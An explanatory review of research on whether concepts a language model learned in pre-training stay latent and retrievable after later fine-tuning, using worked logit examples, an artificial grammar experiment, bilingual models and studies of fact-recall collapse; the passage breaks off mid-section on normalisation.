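# Whether concepts learned in pre-training stay latent and retrievable after later training in language models

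## What it means for a concept to be suppressed or erased

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers train language models in stages. In pre-training, the model processes a very large and varied body of text while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how the network computes, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. Later training is any training after the stage in which the model learned the concept in question. It may be fine-tuning on examples of a task or a style of answer, continued pre-training on another kind of text, or an attempt to make the model unlearn something.

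Fine-tuning text is usually narrower than pre-training text, and Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that it can impair abilities the model acquired earlier. Researchers call this forgetting, though the word implies that the abilities are gone, which may not be true. Suppose a model has processed thousands of court reports, and a company then trains it further on polite customer-service transcripts. Words such as "subpoena", "warrant" and "prosecute" drop out of its output. Someone who reads only the output cannot tell whether the network has lost all connections between these words and the situations they belong to, or still has those connections and merely gives the words a low probability.

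Researchers call a change in either the training text or the prompts a distribution shift. In this example, the training text changed from court reports to transcripts, and a shift like that can make a model stop using a word. The prompts may change too, for instance if a user pastes in a letter from a law firm, and this can sometimes lead the model to use the word again.

### Hidden states, the readout and concepts as directions

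Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. The last step, the readout, multiplies the final hidden state by a table of weights to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) use this form in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* to point out that if training changes the hidden state, the logits change too, even if the readout's weights stay the same. So a word can disappear from the output because the readout changed or because the hidden state reaching it changed.

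Early researchers looked for each concept in a single unit of the network, but they found that one unit tends to respond to several unrelated kinds of thing, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* recounts in its review of the field (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Much current work looks for directions instead. A hidden state of 2,000 numbers is a point in a space of 2,000 dimensions, and a direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each number. If the weighted sum is high whenever the text concerns a legal dispute and low otherwise, the direction represents that concept, at least loosely. This is an idealisation, because a concept may need several directions, and a direction may track a concept without the network using it to pick the next word.

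### An invented example with two words

In a simplified example, a model can complete the sentence "In her complaint the customer used the word …" only with "refund" or "sue". After pre-training, both words have a logit of 2, so each has a probability of e²/(e² + e²), or 50%. Later training on transcripts in which nobody sues lowers the logit of "sue" by 5, to −3. Its probability falls to e⁻³/(e⁻³ + e²), or 0.67%, which is about one completion in 150. A tester who samples 100 completions has roughly an even chance of never seeing the word.

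Suppose the same sentence now follows a paragraph in which the customer's lawyer sets a deadline, and that in pre-training the model learned a link from such contexts to the word "sue" that adds 6 to its logit. If later training left the link intact, the logit of "sue" rises from −3 to 3, compared with 2 for "refund", and its probability rises to 73%. In this case the concept was only suppressed, because later training put a fixed penalty on the word without changing its link to legal threats. If later training cut the link, the lawyer's paragraph adds nothing to the logit and the probability of "sue" stays at 0.67%.

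Both models assign "sue" a probability of 0.67% after the plain prompt, so no amount of sampling from ordinary prompts would distinguish them. The recovery to 73% is only partial, because the penalty still applies when the context brings the word back. Before the later training, the same paragraph would have raised "sue" to a logit of 8 and a probability of 99.75%.

The link also has two parts, and either can fail alone. The lawyer's paragraph has to move the hidden state along the legal-dispute direction, and the readout has to turn that movement into a higher logit for "sue". If only the second part fails, the probability of "sue" stays at 0.67% even though the hidden state still moves in the legal-dispute direction. Calling the concept erased would be odd in that case, but a tester who used only prompts would probably do so.

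### Four tests that can disagree

The simplest test is whether the word appears in ordinary output. Most evaluations measure this, but the example shows that the word's absence is weak evidence that the concept has been erased.

A tester can also try a different prompt, such as one with new wording, a legal context, or a few worked examples. Prompting does not change the weights, so a success is good evidence that the model already held the concept, provided the prompt did not supply the answer. A failure is weaker evidence that the concept is absent, because some prompts always remain untried.

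A researcher with access to a network's internals can train a probe, a small classifier or regression that reads a property from hidden states. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) used a similar method on BERT, an early language model that is small by today's standards. They trained a separate decoder for each layer to fill in blanks such as the capital of Germany. Intermediate layers contributed between 17% and 60% of all the knowledge they found, so the usual practice of testing only the last layer had undercounted it. Some of this gap existed before any fine-tuning, which means a fact can be present inside a network but missing from its output even without later training.

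The last test is relearning, in which the researcher trains the model on the concept again and compares how much training it needs with how much is needed by a model that never learned the concept. If the first model needs less, that counts as evidence that something of the concept survived, even if no prompt elicited it and no probe detected it.

Testing only what a model generates can suggest that it has forgotten a concept that other tests still detect. Luo and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on a mixture of English and French, then continued on English alone. The model stopped generating French well before the hundredth step of this later training. For a while after that, a French context still helped the model predict English text, and renewed training on French restored the language immediately. Both effects declined only with longer training on English.

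Applied to the invented example, the tests should give the following results, if later training did the stated damage and nothing else.

| | Penalty on "sue" only | Readout no longer responds to legal context | Hidden state no longer responds to legal context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sue" after the plain prompt | 0.67% | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| "Sue" after the lawyer's paragraph | 73% | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| Probe for legal dispute | Finds it | Finds it | Finds no more than in a model that never learned it |
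| Relearning | Much faster than first learning | Probably faster | No faster, unless something survives elsewhere |

A concept is suppressed if the model rarely or never produces it in ordinary use but some test can still detect it. It is latent if it is present in the weights or hidden states but does not appear in the output. It is retrievable if a stated method can bring it back into the output. The method has to be stated because brief training may bring back a concept that no prompt can. In the middle column of the table, "sue" is latent and can be retrieved by training, but not by the lawyer's paragraph.

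### Why "erased" needs a comparison model

Of these terms, "erased" is the hardest to justify. Even a model that never learned a concept would score above zero on some tests for it, so erasure can't require a score of zero on every test. A prompt full of lawyers and deadlines supplies much of the answer, and a model that had never seen the word "subpoena" might copy it from the prompt. A probe for legal enforcement can succeed by detecting "court" and "judge". Relearning tests are the hardest to interpret, because a pre-trained model already knows English grammar and a good deal about quarrels and officials, so it will learn a legal term quickly whether or not it once knew it. If a model relearns "subpoena" in fifty steps, a researcher needs to know how many steps a comparable model takes to learn it for the first time. If that model also takes fifty, the result is no evidence that any of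 the concept had survived.

A concept is erased when no test finds more of it in a model than in a comparable model that never learned it. The comparison model must have the same design, the same amount of training and the same later training, and its pre-training text must differ only in lacking the concept. Researchers can arrange this with artificial data. For a large commercial model, someone would have to repeat the pre-training on filtered text. With the vocabulary of legal enforcement, it is hard to say where the filter would stop, because police and courts appear so often in novels and news. Partly for this reason, most of the evidence on erasure comes from small or open models. For the largest systems, researchers can usually claim only that the tests tried so far have not found the concept.

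### Where the distinction comes from

Psychologists drew this distinction long before neural networks existed. In *Memory* (1885), Ebbinghaus set out three accounts of forgetting. In the first, later impressions cover earlier ones, which persist unchanged underneath. In the second, older ideas sink and weaken into mere dispositions. In the third, a complex idea breaks up and parts of it are lost. He thought introspection was much too vague to decide between them, so he measured the work of relearning instead. He learned series of nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without error, waited, and relearned them to the same standard. The first learning saved him half of the work after an hour, about a third after a day, and a fifth after a month.

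The saving in relearning is only meaningful when compared with the work needed "when such dispositions and fragments are absent", as Ebbinghaus put it. For nonsense syllables, he used his own first learning as that baseline. A language model's first learning is a worse baseline, because the model was also learning everything else, including English, when it first learned "warrant". This is a further reason to use a separate model as the baseline.

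The terms used to distinguish storage from access come mainly from Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. They gave high-school students lists of words grouped under category names, such as "weapons" or "professions", and analysed the records of 929 students. Half of the students then recalled the words on a blank sheet and half on a sheet that listed the category names. Both groups were treated the same until recall, so any difference in recall had to be a difference in access. On the list of 48 words from 48 categories, the category names raised recall by 19.8 words, or 126%. Those additional words were available in memory but not accessible without the category names.

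They also recognized that a student might simply guess "cannon" on reading "weapons". They used published norms of free association to estimate how often a guess would match a word on the list. For the list with the smallest reliable difference, guessing accounted for about 0.16 of a word, and the actual difference was more than ten times that. The norms provided an estimate of how well someone would do with the cue but without having learned the list, which is what a comparison model provides for a network.

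Neural network researchers approached the problem through forgetting that looked total. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small network on the 17 addition facts that involve the number one until it made no mistakes, then trained it on the 17 that involve the number two. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference and attributed it to the network storing everything in a single set of weights.

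However, they measured forgetting by the network's output. Hetherington and Seidenberg used Ebbinghaus's savings method and found that networks that seemed to have lost everything could often relearn the old material very quickly. There is also some reason to doubt that this collapse applies directly to language models. French reports that when McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain, later learning no longer caused catastrophic interference.

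Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, showed how old associations might come back. They gave each connection a slow weight for lasting knowledge and a fast weight that decays towards zero. Their network learned 100 random pairings of ten-digit binary patterns, then five new pairings with no rehearsal of the old ones, which damaged the old ones. When they retrained the network on only ten of the original hundred, the other ninety improved too, and in the early stages almost as much as the ten. Since the pairings were random, the ten contained no information about the ninety, which suggests that the weights still held some trace of them. Their explanation is that each pairing is spread over many connections, so retraining on a few pairings pushes all the weights back towards their old values. If language models behave the same way, brief training on "warrant"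 might also bring back "subpoena".

Savings of this kind are common in networks but not guaranteed. French adds that later work found catastrophic forgetting that was not shallow in this way.

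## Why behaviour changes before the representation does

Whether forgetting is shallow may depend on how long the later training lasts. Luo and colleagues' English-French model stopped writing French before it lost the ability to use it. They ran their main experiments on an artificial language whose rules they generated, so they knew exactly what the network could learn in pre-training and what the later training left out.

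### A grammar with removable rules

The language comes from the Random Hierarchy Model, a method for generating random grammars. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* to measure how much data a network needs to learn a layered structure. In Luo and colleagues' version, each sequence starts as a single symbol, the root. In each round, rules replace every symbol with a pair, so after four rounds there are 16 symbols, which are the tokens the network reads. The rules are numbered from level 4, which expands the root, down to level 1, which produces the tokens.

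Each level has 24 possible symbols, and in the main experiment each symbol has six synonymous rules, which are different ways of expressing it. In English, a symbol for "legal threat" might expand into "lawyer" and "deadline", or into "court" and "claim". No pair of symbols can come from more than one parent, so a valid sequence has only one possible derivation.

This grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences. The network, a transformer with 12.6 million weights, processed about one in 90,000 of them over a million steps of pre-training, so it had to learn the rules rather than memorise the language. Cagnetta and colleagues had already found that their networks began to solve the task at the same amount of training data at which they came to compute nearly the same hidden state when one synonym replaced another. A network that treats synonyms alike has, in this sense, learned the concept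 they express.

For fine-tuning, Luo and colleagues deleted half of the rules for every symbol at every level, leaving three per symbol, a number they call m_keep. The remaining grammar allows about 344 million sequences, or one in 32,768 of the original ones. They then trained the network on these sequences alone. There were no new rules to learn and no penalty for using deleted ones, just as the customer-service transcripts contain no instruction to avoid "subpoena".

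### Output, hidden states and context

To measure behaviour, Luo and colleagues sampled 8,192 sequences from the network at regular points in fine-tuning. They worked out which rules had produced each sequence and calculated the share of deleted rules. This share, called the generation probe, starts at about one half.

Their measure of the representation, q^R, compares a sequence that uses only kept rules with the same sequence after a deleted synonym replaces one of those rules. This swap does not change the correct last token. For each sequence, the researchers take the hidden state from which the network predicts that token and rescale each of its 512 numbers to a common mean and spread. They then multiply the two states number by number and average the products. A value near 1 means that the network still treats the deleted rule as a synonym. For comparison, they also replaced the symbol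 itself with a different one. If q^R falls to the value this replacement gives, the network no longer connects the deleted rule with its old meaning. As a check, they trained a linear probe to read symbols expressed by kept rules and tested it on deleted ones.

They also measured how well the network predicted the last token in three families of test sequences. The first used only kept rules, and the second used only deleted rules. The third used kept rules on the path from the root to the last token and deleted rules everywhere else. A model that never writes "subpoena" but can still predict an ordinary reply to a letter containing the word would do badly on the second family and well on the third.

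The share of deleted rules in the output fell first, reaching nearly zero at every level, beginning with level 1 and ending with the root. q^R stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. Predictions for the second family got worse as soon as the deleted rules left the output, while those for the third stayed close to the best achievable until q^R fell, then got worse too. In between, the network almost never used a deleted rule in its output but still interpreted it correctly in context, and it could relearn most of the deleted rules faster than an untrained network learns them. The pattern was the same in grammars with eight and ten rules per symbol.

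Putting deleted rules in the prompt did not make the network use them again. Luo and colleagues gave it the first half of a sequence from the original grammar and let it write the second half. Nearly all the rules it used within the second half were ones that had been kept. Yet the second half usually fitted the first, even when the first contained deleted rules, so the network must have identified the symbol those rules expressed. This resembles the invented model whose hidden state still responds to the lawyer's paragraph but whose readout no longer turns that response into "sue". Much later in fine-tuning, the network began to write second halves that did not fit, but almost only when the first half contained deleted rules.

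### Why suppression is fast

Suppression took longer at higher levels of the grammar. If t is the number of fine-tuning steps before the deleted rules at level ℓ drop out of the output, the measurements are consistent with

t ∝ m_keep^(ℓ/2).

With m_keep = 3, this gives √3 ≈ 1.7 for level 1 and 3² = 9 for level 4, so level 4 takes about 5.2 times as long to suppress. The time to learn level ℓ in pre-training rises much more steeply, growing as m^(ℓ+1) from level 2 upwards, where m is the full number of rules per symbol. With six rules, learning level 4 takes 36 times as long as learning level 2, whereas suppressing level 4 takes only three times as long as suppressing level 2. Luo and colleagues think this is mainly because fine-tuning reuses the hierarchy the network has already learned.

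They explain the scaling by looking at the first gradient, which gives the direction and size of the first change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. If the hidden states stay fixed and only the readout changes, the first update shifts each token's logit in proportion to the change in how often that token follows the context, from the old text to the new. At level 1, each token has six possible successors, each with a probability of about 1/6. After the deletion, three of them have a probability of about 1/3 and the other three have a probability of 0, so each probability changes by about 1/6.

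At higher levels, many different routes through the grammar lead to the same token. Deleting some of them changes its overall probability less, because the gains and losses partly cancel. The typical change per token, averaged over a vocabulary of v symbols, is

√[(1/v)(1/m_keep^ℓ − 1/m^ℓ)].

For this grammar, the signal is 0.083 at level 1 and 0.022 at level 4. If suppression time is inversely proportional to the signal, suppression should take 3.8 times as long at level 4 as at level 1. The figure of 5.2 comes from the simpler formula, which drops the second term by assuming that m_keep is much smaller than m. This approximation is rough when half the rules survive.

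Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can justify the argument only for level 1. Predictions at higher levels depend on combinations of symbols that a simple readout can't capture, and by the time those levels change, the changes at level 1 have already altered the gradient. They tested this with a linearised network, a straight-line approximation of the real network around its pre-trained weights. The linearised network suppressed level 1 rules on the same schedule as the real one but was slower at every higher level. So the scaling observed at the upper levels is still unexplained. The test also shows that some of the network's internal features, not just the readout, have to adapt in the early stage, even though deleted and kept synonyms continue to produce matching hidden states.

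### Why the representation drifts later

The two-word example shows why the pressure on a suppressed word soon fades. When "sue" has a probability of 50% and never appears in the training text, the gradient pushes its logit down with a strength of 0.5, the gap between the predicted and actual frequency. Once the probability falls to 0.67%, the strength is only 0.0067. Meanwhile, nothing in the transcripts tests whether "warrant" and "subpoena" still lead to similar hidden states. Luo and colleagues suggest that the average update therefore neither damages nor protects the representation of a deleted rule, and that noise eventually destroys it. The noise arises because each update comes from a small random batch of text and so differs somewhat from the average.

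The noise matters because of Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so every step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, η, even when the gradient is small. If successive steps point the same way, a weight moves about ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, most of the steps cancel and the distance grows only as η√t.

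Suppose a weight has to move 100 step lengths before the network's behaviour changes. Suppression pushes the weight steadily in one direction and takes 100 steps, while drift is a random walk and takes about 100², or 10,000. If the learning rate η is ten times lower, each step is a tenth as long, so suppression takes 1,000 steps and drift about a million. The time therefore scales as 1/η for suppression and 1/η² for drift.

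Luo and colleagues tested this with three values of the learning rate η that spanned a factor of ten. The curves for the share of deleted rules coincided when plotted against the number of steps times η, and the curves for q^R coincided when plotted against the number of steps times η². In the later stage, the weights' distance from their pre-trained values also grew roughly as the square root of time, as it would in a random walk. These results are good evidence for the proposed mechanism, since a steady push on the representations would have made the curves for both measures coincide when steps were multiplied by η.

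Fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable long after they had left the output, which might also have degraded the representations. To rule this out, the researchers changed the training objective to ignore any wrong token whose logit was more than 8 below the highest one, meaning it was about 3,000 times less probable than the most probable token. The share of deleted rules then stopped falling at a small value, but q^R declined exactly as before.

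Two further interventions changed the timing of the slow stage but not the fast one. The first pulled every weight a small fraction of the way back to its pre-trained value at each step. A weak pull delayed the loss of the representations, and a strong enough one prevented it for the whole run, although the deleted rules still vanished from the output as quickly as before. The second was weight decay, a common technique that pulls every weight towards zero. It moves weights away from their pre-trained values over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a strength of 0.1, this takes 100,000 steps. When this time was shorter than the time noise would have needed, the representations disappeared sooner. Two models that differ only in one of these training settings could therefore avoid "subpoena" equally well,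 even though only one of them had lost the concept.

### Drift in a model that keeps practising

A network can keep what it has learned while its hidden states drift. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) worked out how noisy updates affect a simple network that continues to train on the same inputs. Training corrects noise that would worsen performance, which keeps that noise within bounds. Noise in directions that don't affect performance goes uncorrected, so the hidden states drift while the output stays the same. They also found that the representation of a frequent input drifts more slowly than that of a rare one.

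Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, observed something similar during the pre-training of OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model. He identified the 5% of neurons that responded most to each of 169 elements of the Python programming language. Membership of these groups was still changing after two trillion tokens. For the 16 elements on which he could measure prediction, performance had settled within the first 4% of that training, and a linear probe could still detect the elements from the network's activations with a median accuracy above 99%. Python remained in the training data throughout, so training presumably corrected any drift that would have hurt the model's predictions, which it could not do for the deleted rules in the artificial grammar.

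In the one layer Wilam examined, weights moved less than they would in a simple random walk with independent steps. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, they covered 65% of the expected distance early in training and 30% late. If fine-tuning behaves the same way, noise could take longer to erase a concept than the 1/η² rule implies. The theory for the two-layer network also predicts that more frequent Python elements drift more slowly, but he did not find this.

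In all the grammar results so far, the later training text was only narrower than the original text. Luo and colleagues instead replaced the rules at one level with new random ones. The network's predictions worsened to roughly what it could achieve using only the levels below, and then it slowly learned the new grammar level by level. Luo and colleagues tested the network only on the new rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether the old representations survived.

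### English, French, Turkish and Python

The bilingual experiment applies the same tests to ordinary text. Luo and colleagues took web documents, machine-translated every sentence, and rebuilt each document by randomly choosing the English or French version of each sentence. They trained a model with 34 million weights on these mixed documents for 100,000 steps, then switched to English alone. The model's representation of French began to deteriorate only after about 100 steps of English, by which time the model had already stopped writing French.

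To detect the deterioration, the researchers compared the model's hidden state at the end of a French sentence with its hidden state after the same words in scrambled order. A model that can process French should compute different states for the two. After step 100 the states rapidly became more alike, while the model could still tell English sentences from scrambled ones. Another test measured how much the preceding context improved the model's predictions, by replacing it with unrelated sentences from other documents. Before the transition, relevant context helped as much in French as in English. Afterwards most of the benefit in French disappeared, and by the end of fine-tuning it was almost as small as in a model never trained on French. On this test, French came close to being erased in the strict sense. Fine-tuning on French alone degraded English in the same way, and an English-Turkish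 model behaved similarly, although the two languages have very different syntax.

These results are better evidence for the order of events than for the explanation. The bilingual models were all fine-tuned at the same learning rate, so we can't check whether the slow stage follows the 1/η² rule. Weight decay is not the cause, because at these settings it would need about 170,000 steps to take effect, and models without it showed the same pattern. But a hundred steps also seems very few for noise to build up. Learning more English may damage French directly, since the two languages share most of the network's weights. That would not happen in the grammar if the average update does not affect the deleted rules.

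The largest models in the study were two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for writing code, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 835,000 Python files after converting the formatting to one style, for instance by replacing tabs with four spaces. The programs did not change, so the other styles served as the deleted synonyms. Behaviour and representation separated in a similar way, but only in limited cases. This is much weaker evidence than the grammar provides, and a choice between tabs and spaces is also far simpler to represent than legal enforcement.

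### Learning rates in larger models

If suppression depends on ηt and noise on η√t, a lower learning rate should do less hidden damage for the same progress on the new text. For a fixed ηt, the distance that noise moves the weights is proportional to √η. A run at one tenth of the learning rate therefore needs ten times as many steps, but noise moves its weights only about 32% as far.

Other experiments found effects in the predicted direction. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports this for very small models trained first on English and then on Spanish, with diminishing returns at the lowest learning rates. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with a billion weights each and compared runs that had reached the same training loss. Higher learning rates left the models worse at general tasks and rotated the main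 directions in their hidden states further from those of the original model. Rofin and colleagues' explanation doesn't rely on accumulated noise. When they enlarged a single update, the rotation grew in proportion to its size but the improvement in the loss grew more slowly, so larger steps caused more rotation for the same improvement.

Much of the rotation came at the start of fine-tuning, but this need not contradict the claim that representations stay intact early on, because the two studies measure different things. Rofin and colleagues compare a model with an earlier version of the same model, whereas q^R compares two inputs to the same model. If all the hidden states rotate together, a deleted rule can still match its synonyms perfectly. In the grammar experiments, "intact" means that the network still treats synonyms alike, though its hidden states may have moved a long way.

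How much a model forgets also depends on its state before fine-tuning. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training. Rofin and colleagues found that checkpoints of SmolLM3, an open model with three billion weights, forgot much more under identical fine-tuning if they came from after this reduction. The number of steps a concept survives in one model may therefore be a poor predictor for another, even at the same learning rate.

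For models with 7 to 14 billion weights, the evidence comes only from their output. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools under different settings. A run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task than the best run but kept 9.27 points more of its earlier performance. Most of the losses were in tasks where the model had to write an answer, such as code or mathematics, while multiple-choice scores remained fairly stable. We would expect this if much of the knowledge survived and the model had mainly become worse at expressing it. But the written and multiple-choice tests covered different abilities, and Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both forms. They also found that the distance the weights had moved did not distinguish runs with severe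 forgetting from the others, so this measure, which tracked drift well in the grammar, may be of little use at this scale.

### Reinforcement learning

Luo and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given text. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning when both reach similar performance on the new task. They attributed this to reinforcement learning's tendency to find solutions whose output probabilities stay close to the original model's. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models and attributed it to the model training on its own output.

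Joshi and colleagues dispute that training on the model's own output is what prevents forgetting. When they chose training settings with earlier abilities in mind, ordinary supervised fine-tuning was competitive on two of three tasks with a method that trains on the model's own output. It did worse on the third, a set of legal questions from the American bar examination. Part of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning may therefore come from comparing it with supervised runs that used needlessly high learning rates.

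Studies of the network's interior also give mixed results. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked at attention heads, which move information between tokens, in a model with three billion weights. After two rounds of training on science questions, 72.5% of the heads that had originally supported the task were still part of the circuit under reinforcement learning, compared with 59% under supervised fine-tuning. Yet the model trained with reinforcement learning had moved further from the original in its output probabilities, which doesn't fit the explanation in *RL's Razor* well. The comparison covers only one model, and the reinforcement learning started after that model had already been through supervised fine-tuning.

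Reinforcement learning can also change representations considerably. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares the direction that best separates reasoning from memorisation in a model's hidden states before and after this training. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged only about 0.45, where 1 means no change. The hidden states moved most in the deepest layers. A probe fitted to the original model might therefore miss a concept that the trained model still represents, but along a different direction.

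Reinforcement learning also uses noisy updates, so if noise drives the slow stage, a similar drift should occur there, though perhaps at a very different speed. Testing this would require tracking a suppressed concept in both the output and the hidden states throughout a run, as Luo and colleagues did for the grammar. Nobody has run the same experiment on the largest commercial systems. Luo and colleagues suggest that models whose suppressed abilities return under a new prompt are between the two stages, but nobody knows how many steps of ordinary fine-tuning would take such a system past the second stage.

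## How learning new facts can hide old ones

In most of the grammar experiments, the later training text contained only what the network had already learned. Real fine-tuning often teaches a model new facts, which can remove old facts from its output within about a hundred training steps. In some experiments, the old facts then partly returned without any further training on them.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, coined the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance without a loss of stored knowledge. They invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthday, a university and an employer, and pre-trained a model on statements about 100,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people, and finally about 20,000 new ones. In the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on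 the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To find out whether the facts had survived, the researchers took checkpoints from many points in the model's training, trained each one briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The answers to one half do not appear in the other, so a model that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero. Checkpoints from the first 150 steps all scored nearly 100%, and the one from the end of training scored 96%. This test was also stricter, because it required the whole answer to match, whereas the 10% figure counts only the first token.

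Zheng and colleagues say the model lost its task alignment, its ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. Freezing the lower layers during the last stage raised final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%, and mixing in 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. However, both rounds of fine-tuning consisted of questions and answers about people, so calling this a loss of task alignment doesn't explain why learning about new people would cause it.

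### Attention or stored associations

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed a similar collapse and looked for its cause. They trained an eight-layer model with 44 million weights on biographies of 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people. Recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, when the model had learned almost nothing about the new ones. Further training did not cause a collapse by itself. When they fine-tuned a model on people who had been rare in pre-training, its accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

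Researchers have considered two explanations for why a model might fail to recall old facts after learning about new people. The first is that the new people disturb attention, which carries information from a person's name to the point where the model predicts an answer, such as where that person works. In that case, the stored facts would be untouched. The second is that the new facts corrupt the store itself. Researchers often describe factual recall as an associative memory, in which a key (the person and the attribute in question) retrieves a value (the answer). Adding new pairs of keys and values could damage the old ones.

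The attention patterns changed very little during fine-tuning, which mostly rules out disturbed attention as the cause of the collapse in this model. A toy network with one hidden layer and no attention also showed the main results when it learned 8,192 pairs and then some new ones. Zucchet and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning erases much of the old knowledge, but they inferred this from the model's predictions. Zheng and colleagues' recovery test suggests that the facts can remain in the model after a collapse like this.

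Some evidence for the attention explanation comes from a larger model. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on unfamiliar facts about invented people. The model's attention to the name in a question then fell, and the more it fell, the more often the model answered wrongly. Adding a small number of familiar facts late in training restored the attention and prevented many of the errors. But the familiar facts may have changed other things in the network too, so this doesn't show that weaker attention caused the errors.

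### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Palit and colleagues found a collapse that partly reverses itself, which helped them work out its cause. They pre-trained an eight-layer transformer on two sets of 2,000 invented people, A and B, until it recalled every fact. For each attribute, they split the possible answers at random into two halves, using one half for the people in A and the other for the people in B.

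They then fine-tuned the model only on 500 new people. In one run the new people, set C, had answers from both halves, and recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. In the other run the new people, set B′, had answers only from the second half, like those in B. Recall of B stayed mostly intact, but recall of A fell to 12% while the model was still learning the new facts. Recall of A partly recovered as the model learned more of them, although the training text contained nothing about A, and then declined slowly.

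At the lowest point, the model still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half for 86% of the facts in A. Its errors came mostly from ranking answers from the other half above the correct ones, rather than from mixing up the people in A.

For example, suppose a model has learned that Alder received a subpoena and Baker received a warrant. Fine-tuning then teaches it whether a shop sent each of its customers a refund or a voucher. Suppose this lowers the logits of "subpoena" and "warrant" by 2 for everyone, and raises the logit of "refund" by 3 and that of "voucher" by 2.

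| Logits | "subpoena" | "warrant" | "refund" | "voucher" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, before | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Alder, after | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Baker, before | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Baker, after | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The model now answers "refund" for both people. For Alder, the probability of "subpoena" has fallen from 93% to 24%, but the word is still about 20 times as probable as "warrant", the same ratio as before. Anyone who knew the shift could subtract it and recover both answers.

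Subtracting the common shift doesn't undo a change that affects only Alder. If fine-tuning also lowers her logit for "subpoena" by 2 and raises the one for "voucher" by 4, the subtraction leaves "subpoena" at 4 and "voucher" at 5, so the answer is still wrong.

### Why all the old facts move together

To explain the common shift, Palit and colleagues built a minimal associative memory. Each fact i has a key

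k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i,

where μ is a direction that all the keys share, e_i is a random direction specific to the fact, and α sets how much of the key is shared. In the biographies, the shared part corresponds to wording such as "The hometown of … is" and the specific part to the person's name. The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix W₁ to get a hidden state, rescales this state to a fixed length, and multiplies it by the readout W₂ to get the logits.

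When the network learns a new fact b, training changes W₁ in proportion to the key k_b and the error δ_b, which is the direction in which moving the hidden state would worsen the prediction fastest. The change also moves the hidden state of every other fact whose key overlaps with k_b. For an old fact a, the overlap is the dot product of the two keys. This is close to α, because both keys contain μ and random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The hidden state of a therefore moves at a rate of

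dh_a/dt ≈ −α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average error over all the new facts. This rate is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move together.

The main simulation uses an α of 0.5 and 128 new facts. The part that the new facts' errors share enters every hidden state with a weight of 0.5, while the error of a single new fact enters its own hidden state with a weight of 1/128, 64 times smaller. This is why the shift appears well before the network has learned the individual facts.

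The errors must also push in the same direction, or they cancel out when averaged. Before fine-tuning, the network spreads its guesses about unknown people over both halves of the vocabulary. If all the new answers lie in one half, every error pushes the predictions towards that half. When the researchers drew the new answers from both halves, the old hidden states still moved together almost as far, but the push towards one half was a tenth as large, and only gradual forgetting remained. If language models work the same way, text in which every dispute ends in a refund should hide "subpoena" more than equally unfamiliar text with varied outcomes.

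### Why the shift can reverse

The old facts can come back because of normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. A hidden state can be split into a shared part of length s, along the direction of the shift, and an individual part of length σ, at right angles to it. If σ is 3 and s grows from 0 to 4, the total length grows from 3 to 5, so after rescaling the individual part has only 3/5 of its former influence on the logits.

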